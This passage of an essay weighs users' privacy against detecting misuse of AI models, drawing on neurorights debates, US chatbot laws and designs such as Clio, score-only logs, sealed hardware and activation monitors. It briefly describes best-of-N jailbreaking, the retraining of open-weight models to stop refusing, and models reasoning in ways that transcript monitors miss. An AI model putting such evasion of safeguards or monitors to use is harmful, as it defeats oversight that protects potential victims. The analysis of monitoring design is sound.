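A classifier that marks a passage as violent so that the assistant declines to continue it may fall outside these rules, because it describes the text and not the writer. Once the provider ties the mark to the diarist's account and treats it as evidence that he may be dangerous, the mark meets all three conditions. Calling the result a "risk score" would not change this, because Horiuchi looks at how people use an output and not at its name. A reviewer who reads the page without the software's help falls outside the rules, because Horiuchi excludes unaided human interpretation,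 even though the diarist would probably mind a stranger reading it more than he would mind the software.

The provider's duties would then depend on several questions, and the answers significantly affect referrals. Horiuchi would presume a practice unlawful if it meets three conditions. First, the practice is hidden from the person, or the person cannot refuse it without serious disadvantage. Second, it concerns a "core attribute", and Horiuchi lists intention as one. Third, someone uses the result for manipulation or for a major decision in a field such as employment or policing.

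A classifier that infers violent intent and leads to a police referral plausibly has the last two features. Its legality could then depend on whether users know about it, which Horiuchi would judge by the timing, placement and visibility of the notice. A sentence deep in a privacy policy might well fail, while a short notice in the chat window should pass.

Making the legality of monitoring depend on adequate notice seems too strict. If the provider had given poor notice, its monitoring would be presumptively prohibited even if its classifier had found the message from the man waiting in the car park with a knife. Horiuchi allows exceptions, but they require legal authority and independent authorisation, which a company acting on its own would not normally have. Penalising the provider for poor notice would make more sense than a presumption against acting on the message.

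The proposal works much better if users get clear notice and have a real alternative. A classifier used for referrals would fall into the strictest tier of permitted practices. The provider would have to test it for that use, document its thresholds, submit to independent review, give users a way to contest the result and let a human reviewer overrule it. These requirements would address much of Brinsa's complaint that Anthropic's policies do not specify who decides to report a user or what threshold applies.

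To contest a score, a user also needs evidence of how the company produced it. Horiuchi would make companies record the context behind each inference, but the more thoroughly a provider does this, the more of the user's writing it keeps. Deleting both the score and the text would protect the diarist better than keeping them so that he could dispute them.

Horiuchi concedes that the tiers are provisional and untested, and would prefer the simpler alternative of regulating only harmful acts, such as covert manipulation or unfair hiring, wherever lawmakers can define the act directly. That alternative suits referrals fairly well, because a legislature could set a threshold for reporting users to the police without defining a mental-state inference. It would do less about a stored score that has not yet led to any decision.

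### Whether new rights are needed at all

Susser and Cabrera think ordinary privacy law can deal with brain data if it is better applied. They use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a nurse but not to an employer. After examining medicine, criminal justice and marketing, they find that brain data raises no privacy problems beyond those already raised by genetic testing or online tracking. They also warn that stressing what is special about the brain could weaken efforts to pass stronger privacy laws for other kinds of data.

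Their approach serves the diarist better than most neurorights do, because one can ask separately whether it is appropriate for his page to reach a safety reviewer, a team training a new model, an advertiser or the police, without deciding whether the page is part of his mind. But these norms are unsettled for assistants, because people use the same product as a diary, an adviser and a search engine, and the providers' own policies are shaping what users come to expect.

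In Europe, typed text needs no special category because ordinary privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects personal data in any form. But Horiuchi replies that existing rules often depend on features that a harmful inference may lack. The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing matters such as health, religion or political opinions, and an inference that a user intends to hurt their manager does not obviously qualify. Its rule on automated decisions applies only when software decides alone, so it does not cover a provider whose reviewers make a real judgement before each referral. Magee and colleagues also noted in 2024 that many American states had no general consumer privacy law.

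In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, Stephen Rainey, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that brain scanners predict mental states from data rather than read them. Rainey draws on externalism, the view that what a person is thinking depends partly on the world outside the head. In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a planet is just like Earth except that the metal its people call gold has a different chemical structure. Someone there who thinks about "gold" is thinking about a different metal from someone on Earth, and a brain scan alone would not reveal which. The harm, for Rainey, is that other people may trust the scanner's prediction over the person's own account. Since the danger lies in the data, Rainey thinks that data regulation can address it and that new rights appear unnecessary.

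Clark and Chalmers are externalists. Others use their extended mind thesis to argue for more protection, but Rainey uses it to argue that the brain is the wrong place to look for thoughts.

The argument applies only partly to typed text. Rainey contrasts brain data with a written page, which at least contains words to read. But those words don't establish the diarist's intention, because a novelist could have written the same sentences. A classifier that infers intent is therefore predicting it, and the diarist could suffer the harm Rainey describes if a reviewer or a police officer believes the score instead of him. One reply is that a right could protect people from being judged by such predictions, even if nobody's mind has been read. Rainey accepts that neurorights could do this, but objects to justifying them by a threat that does not exist.

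Philipp Kellmeyer takes a middle position in *‘Neurorights’*. He argues that the main problem is a lack of ways to enforce fundamental rights, whether or not we need new ones. He also thinks the concepts need work. His definition of mental privacy covers active brain processes and experiences that are exceptionally hard for outsiders to reach, which would seem to exclude anything the diarist has typed. But he adds that data from phones and other everyday devices may support similar inferences, and that writers have not settled whether the law should protect the data, the information extracted from it, or how people use it.

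The diarist cannot keep his words from the provider's servers, so protecting the data alone would achieve little. He could still benefit from limits on what the provider infers from his words and what it does next. Kellmeyer suggests having trustworthy institutions hold sensitive data on people's behalf, so that the company selling the assistant would not also decide who may examine the records.

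The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, whom Kellmeyer lists among those who think existing human rights are enough, objects that if every new technology brings new fundamental rights, each right may carry less weight. Kellmeyer adds that rights can conflict, so a new one makes it more complicated to balance them in every later case. A court that already has to weigh the diarist's privacy and free expression against his manager's safety would gain little from a separate right to mental privacy unless it protected something that existing rights do not.

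Defenders of neurorights can answer that older rights did not obviously cover brain recordings, and that the Chilean senator got his data deleted. These are fair reasons to name a new danger, but they are weaker for typed conversations, which the right to privacy already covers. The objection doesn't apply to Horiuchi's proposal, because lawmakers could add it to existing privacy, employment or consumer law without declaring a new right.

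### Chatbot laws that require detection

While some legislators were restricting what companies may learn from the brain, others began requiring chatbot companies to monitor conversations. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a New York law, in force since 5 November 2025, that requires them to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that similar laws in Oregon and Washington will take effect on 1 January 2027.

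These laws cover companion chatbots, which provide something like a relationship. Each statute's definition will determine whether it also covers a general assistant that someone uses as a diary. More laws may follow, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

To detect suicidal thoughts, an operator has to examine what users write. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they use to detect such thoughts. Mayer Brown (2026) summarises Washington's law as requiring "reasonable methods" for identifying expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, followed by an automated or human response that directs the user to help.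 According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), operators in Washington and Oregon must have these procedures in place, and publish them, before they offer the product.

California therefore treats brain data recorded by a headband as sensitive, and also requires some companies to measure suicidal thinking from what people type. The two laws are consistent, because information can be sensitive and still worth examining for a good purpose. The duties concerning suicidal thinking are also narrower than the monitoring that providers already do. They usually lead to a referral to a crisis line rather than to the police. Washington permits a fully automated response, so nobody has to read the conversation. The annual reports must not contain information that identifies users.

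Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's law doesn't define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation", so developers must decide which remarks count. Orrick notes that users can sue for damages under the Oregon and Washington laws. A company that fears being sued over a missed warning has reason to set its classifier to flag gloomy poetry and dark jokes, and perhaps to keep records showing that it did. Once it scans every message for one danger, adding another category also takes fairly little extra work.

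In terms of cognitive liberty, it is odd that these legislatures have made detection compulsory for self-harm, while American law generally lets providers decide whether to report threats against others. Someone who writes about wanting to die is mainly a danger to himself, so he has a stronger claim to think without being watched than a user who threatens somebody else. The best defence is that the laws require so little in response. A person in despair who gets an unwanted phone number can ignore it and keep writing, and the number may save someone who had not thought of calling.

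## Ways to detect misuse while reading less of what users write

Software can scan both a diarist's page and a message from a man in a car park with a knife, and show a human reviewer only the second. Whether this respects the diarist's privacy depends partly on whether a program can invade privacy at all, which people were already debating when Google launched Gmail.

### Whether a program can invade privacy

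One argument holds that a program cannot invade a diarist's privacy by reading the diary. If the program scans the page, finds it harmless and shows it to nobody, no person has learned anything about the diarist. *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller, 2009) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 2005 that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy".

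In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) supports a similar view with a story. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him that she kept it shut, and he is relieved. Macnish concludes that people lose privacy only when someone accesses their information, not merely when they lose control of it. But a classifier processes every word, while the stranger never opened the diary. The story is therefore a better analogy for storing what users write than for scanning it, unless processing by a program doesn't count as access.

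Müller argues that automated analysis leads to a breach of privacy whether or not the program understands what it analyses. If it does, it breaches privacy as a human reader would. If it doesn't, a person has to finish the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so. Neither part of this argument quite works against misuse monitoring. If understanding were enough for a breach, the assistant would breach a user's privacy by answering him. And a person finishes the analysis only for flagged messages, which are a small share of the total.

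The diarist objects to where the result goes. *The right to privacy and the deep self* (Menges, 2024) defines the right to privacy as a right that others not make personal information flow unless the flow expresses, and does not conflict with, one's deep self. The diarist wants his words to reach the assistant but not a reviewer, and a flag can send them to one.

A column in The Register (2004) criticized Gmail, which scanned email to choose advertisements, arguing that a computer invades privacy if it learns the content of a message and acts on it. This argument is more convincing than Müller's dilemma, because a program can end the diarist's chat or make later answers more guarded without any person reading the chat. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, also says that whether a human or a computer does the scrutinizing is not the most important issue. Open Rights Group's *Automate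 and chill* points out that European data-protection law applies to scrutiny by either.

Macnish accepts that losing control of private information does harm even when nobody looks at it. If someone else has a person's diary, they could read it at any time, and since the owner can't tell whether they have, it is prudent to act as if they had. Similarly, a user who knows that their messages are scanned may write less frankly for years, even if no person ever reads them.

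The criteria for a scan can also widen. Edge (2021), in *Scanning "private" content*, described how Apple's plan to scan iPhone messages for child sexual abuse material alarmed privacy advocates. UnHerd doubted that Apple could resist a local law requiring it to look for other forbidden material.

A scan that flags nothing intrudes only slightly, and most of the danger comes from what somebody could later do with the text or the result. A good design limits who can read the scanned text, and for what reasons.

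### Summaries of many conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. An AI model first notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups conversations on similar topics and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. An analyst might see a group called "Formulaic content generation for SEO", meaning text written to rank highly in search engines. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

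In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. However, Tamkin and colleagues concede that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to such rich descriptions, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

Clio is good at finding coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. It exposed a network of automated spam accounts, which Anthropic banned. But it would miss the man with the knife, because his plan would form a group of one and Clio discards groups that small. The same rule protects the diarist. Clio hides conversations from the analysts who use it, but the originals stay on Anthropic's servers, where a reviewer can still read them and a court can order Anthropic to hand them over.

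Clio could also help the diarist. Anthropic has used it to find subjects on which its classifiers raise too many alarms. If people who write about anger at work kept setting off the threat classifier, Anthropic could use Clio to spot the pattern without anyone reading their pages.

### Keeping a score without the text

A provider that wants to catch individuals needs a judgement about each conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude make this judgement. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude answers with the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation to reply.

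At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of conversations, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. The percentages measure agreement between two programs, so they don't measure how often either is right about a user's intentions.

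Anthropic's system helps reviewers choose what to read. A more private version would keep the rating and delete the conversation. It would also have to delete the explanation, since a sentence like "user describes making his manager bleed" reveals most of what the diarist wanted to hide. The remaining category and number could justify a refusal or closer automated review, but not a ban or a referral, because nobody could use them to tell the diarist from a novelist or someone planning violence.

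OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a business customer's related requests without giving OpenAI access to the stored text. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

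Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a similar arrangement, in which automated alerts go straight to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee has to look. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

Both systems are for organisations, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Extending them to consumers would be difficult because the customer who receives the alert would also be the suspect. A bank that gets an alert can investigate the employee responsible, but an alert about the man with the knife would go only to him.

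Employees may also be worse off under this arrangement. Suppose the diarist wrote his page using an assistant at work, and the system looked for threats of violence. The provider would learn very little, but the alert would go to his employer, and his manager might hear of it.

### Deleting conversations quickly

Keeping data only briefly protects users from leaks, court orders and later policy changes, but it also destroys evidence that a provider may need. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A system that scored each request and immediately deleted it could miss the pattern.

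For this reason, in June 2026 Anthropic began to keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations whose conversations it had not kept before. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a flagged conversation. They cannot copy it, and every viewing goes into a log they cannot alter. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the policy hard to accept. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until the customer-held system was ready.

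Retaining messages for thirty days is long enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts but too short to catch a plan that develops over six months, unless an early message sets off an alarm and the provider keeps it. Even under "zero retention", some data may remain. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the provider still keeps metadata and safety signals.

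### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to see it. It can also send the user's device a signed statement of which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. The device sends the diarist's page only if it trusts that program. The assistant then reads the page and writes its reply inside the protected environment.

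Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute work on this principle, and Anthropic has outlined its own design. *OpenPcc* (2026) objects that outsiders can't easily verify Google's system, because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program. It adds that Anthropic's white paper gives only a high-level overview. Users still have to trust the provider if nobody outside the company can check the system.

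The provider can run a misuse classifier inside sealed hardware. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

The most important decision is what information may leave the sealed system. If none may, the diarist's conversations are technically inaccessible to others, as Palermos wants. The classifier can still make the assistant refuse a request or suggest a crisis line, but nobody will warn the former boss about the man with the knife. If a grave alert lets a reviewer read the conversation, the boss has some protection, but the diarist's privacy depends on how narrowly the provider defines "grave".

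Attestation could make that definition harder to widen in secret. A provider that added a category would have to change the program, and anyone comparing it with the approved version could detect the change. Publishing the whole classifier would let attackers practise evading it, so it might be better to publish the list of categories and let independent auditors inspect the rest.

Christakis proposes a consumer product along these lines, called Sealed Mode, for sensitive subjects such as health. It would rule out training and advertising, strictly limit storage, minimize human review and use encryption to back up these promises. Sealed Mode would suit the diarist, but the man with the knife could switch it on too, and without an exception for grave threats it would protect them both equally.

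### Models on the user's own machine

The maker of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that determine how the model works, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. If the diarist runs one on his own computer without an internet connection, no provider can score, store or report his page. The police could still search the computer with a warrant, as they could search his desk.

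When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider can read what they write or detect misuse. The model may refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing, and its maker can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For a man planning a stabbing, a local model mainly removes the chance that someone will notice his plan in what he writes. Someone attacking a hospital's network also gets the model's help with the attack. The strongest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, which limits casual misuse but doesn't stop a well-funded group.

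### Monitors of the model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can extract some of the information in them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production are based on tools that translate this activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

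Anthropic wants these monitors mainly to catch misbehaviour by the model. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. The monitors could also look for misuse by users, for example by raising an alert when the model's activity indicates that it has recognised a request as part of an attack. They would miss any attack the model failed to recognise. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

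A monitor that reads a model's activations instead of the transcript may not be more private. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put a set of activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt version is to the original, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions sometimes include a user's gender or occupation, where the model could infer it from the context. A reviewer using such a monitor might therefore learn things about the diarist that he never typed.

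If the extended-mind argument is sound, it may apply better to monitors that read a model's activations than to stored transcripts. On Palermos's test, the diarist and the assistant form one thinking system while they respond to each other. The model's activations are then part of the thinking, and recording them is more like scanning a brain than reading a finished page is. Clark and Chalmers's conditions support the opposite conclusion, because the diarist cannot consult the activations and has never endorsed their contents. A defender of the argument could reply that the diarist can't consult his neurons either. But those conditions were meant for stored beliefs, and the reply helps only if the claim is about the process of thinking.

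Absolute protection for activations would forbid monitors that check whether the assistant is deceiving or manipulating the diarist, even though such monitors protect his thinking. Someone who accepts the extended-mind argument would do better to allow monitors that test the model's conduct and restrict those that describe the user. On the scaffolding view, the activations belong to a tool, but personal details extracted from them still deserve ordinary privacy protection.

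### What should happen after an alert

Technical designs can reduce how many conversations people read, but people will still have to decide on some alerts, and procedural limits matter most at that point.

A provider could be required to get **outside approval** before it refers a user to the police. A judge or an independent specialist on call would read the flagged exchange and decide whether it met a published threshold. This could delay a report, though a decision within a few hours need not have slowed Anthropic's report of the August threat against its chief executive, which took more than three days. An outsider would also have been useful in that case because the company was judging a threat against its own leader. In an emergency, the provider could call the police first and submit its decision for review afterwards. Outside approval would, however, let one more stranger read what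 the user wrote.

**Notice** would let users know when their conversations have been reviewed. Christakis recommends telling people, where feasible, that the provider has escalated their conversation for review, or giving them a record of the kinds of access to it. The diarist might learn that a reviewer had read his page and closed the case. He would probably be upset, but he could then complain or change what he confides. A provider would have to delay the notice if it might help someone carry out an attack, but the delay should have a fixed limit.

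An **appeal** has to be able to undo the damage. The digital-rights group EFF describes two cases in which Google's scans led to false accusations of child abuse. Google's human review failed to catch the mistakes, and the company refused to correct the harm. Someone other than the original reviewer should therefore decide the appeal. If it succeeds, the provider should have to tell the police that it was wrong. The provider should also remove the conversation from the data used to train safety models, because leaving it in could cause the next classifier to repeat the mistake.

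**Published counts** of conversations flagged, read and referred would let outsiders judge whether the system is proportionate. An access log that reviewers cannot alter, like the one Anthropic describes for its business customers, would let an auditor check the figures.

Finally, a provider could reserve its most intrusive scanning for the **gravest harms**, such as threats to life, weapons that could kill many people, child sexual abuse and serious attacks on computer networks. It could use group summaries to deal with spam and refusals to deal with minor rule-breaking. This would leave some victims less protected, including people cheated by a fraudster who works alone. The provider would also need a safeguard against gradually expanding the list, such as a requirement to announce any addition before it takes effect.

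### Comparing the designs

The table gives rough ratings of each design's secrecy (how well it keeps a user's words from other people), detection (how much serious misuse it could catch), and accountability (how easily users or outsiders could discover and correct a mistake).

| Design | Secrecy | Detection | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group summaries | Medium: the provider still has the text | High for networks, very low for one planner | Low: users cannot see how the system treats them |
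| Score kept, text deleted | High | Medium: no context to judge intent | Low: nobody can check the score |
| Deletion after 30 days | Medium | Medium: misses slow plans | Medium: possible while the text exists |
| Logs held by a business customer | High from the provider, low from an employer | High within organisations | High for the customer, low for its employees |
| Sealed hardware, nothing leaves | Very high | Low: can refuse but cannot warn | Medium, if outsiders can inspect the program |
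| Sealed hardware, grave alerts opened | High for most users | Medium to high | High, with outside approval and appeal |
| Model on the user's own machine | Very high | None by a provider | Little needed: no provider acts on the text |
| Monitors of internal activity | Uncertain: may reveal unstated traits | Unproven | Low: users cannot easily contest the result |

Someone who wants near-absolute protection for mental data could accept a local model or sealed hardware that never opens. They would reject monitors that translate the model's activity into descriptions of the user, and probably group summaries too, since the provider keeps the originals. McCarthy-Jones's 2026 essay is mainly about the state, so someone who agrees with it could allow more scanning by providers as long as the results never reached the police.

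People who consider typed conversations private, but not absolutely so, have more options. Defenders of weak ethical parity, the scaffolding view or Richards's intellectual privacy could accept sealed hardware that reveals conversations only for grave threats, if outsiders can inspect it and someone independent approves each referral. They could also accept 30-day storage for an unusually dangerous model, but would want a better reason to apply it to a diary.

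People whose first concern is the potential victim need a design that lets someone read enough of a flagged conversation to judge it and then raise the alarm. Sealed hardware with an exception meets that need, and so could Van Dort's tipline if a reviewer at the provider first found a serious threat. They have no reason to oppose group summaries, but would think them inadequate without a way to find one dangerous person. They could tolerate local models that add little to what a library offers, but would have good reason to oppose publishing the weights of any model that can break into a defended network. That would bring them into conflict with anyone who thinks cognitive liberty includes the freedom to run such a tool in private.
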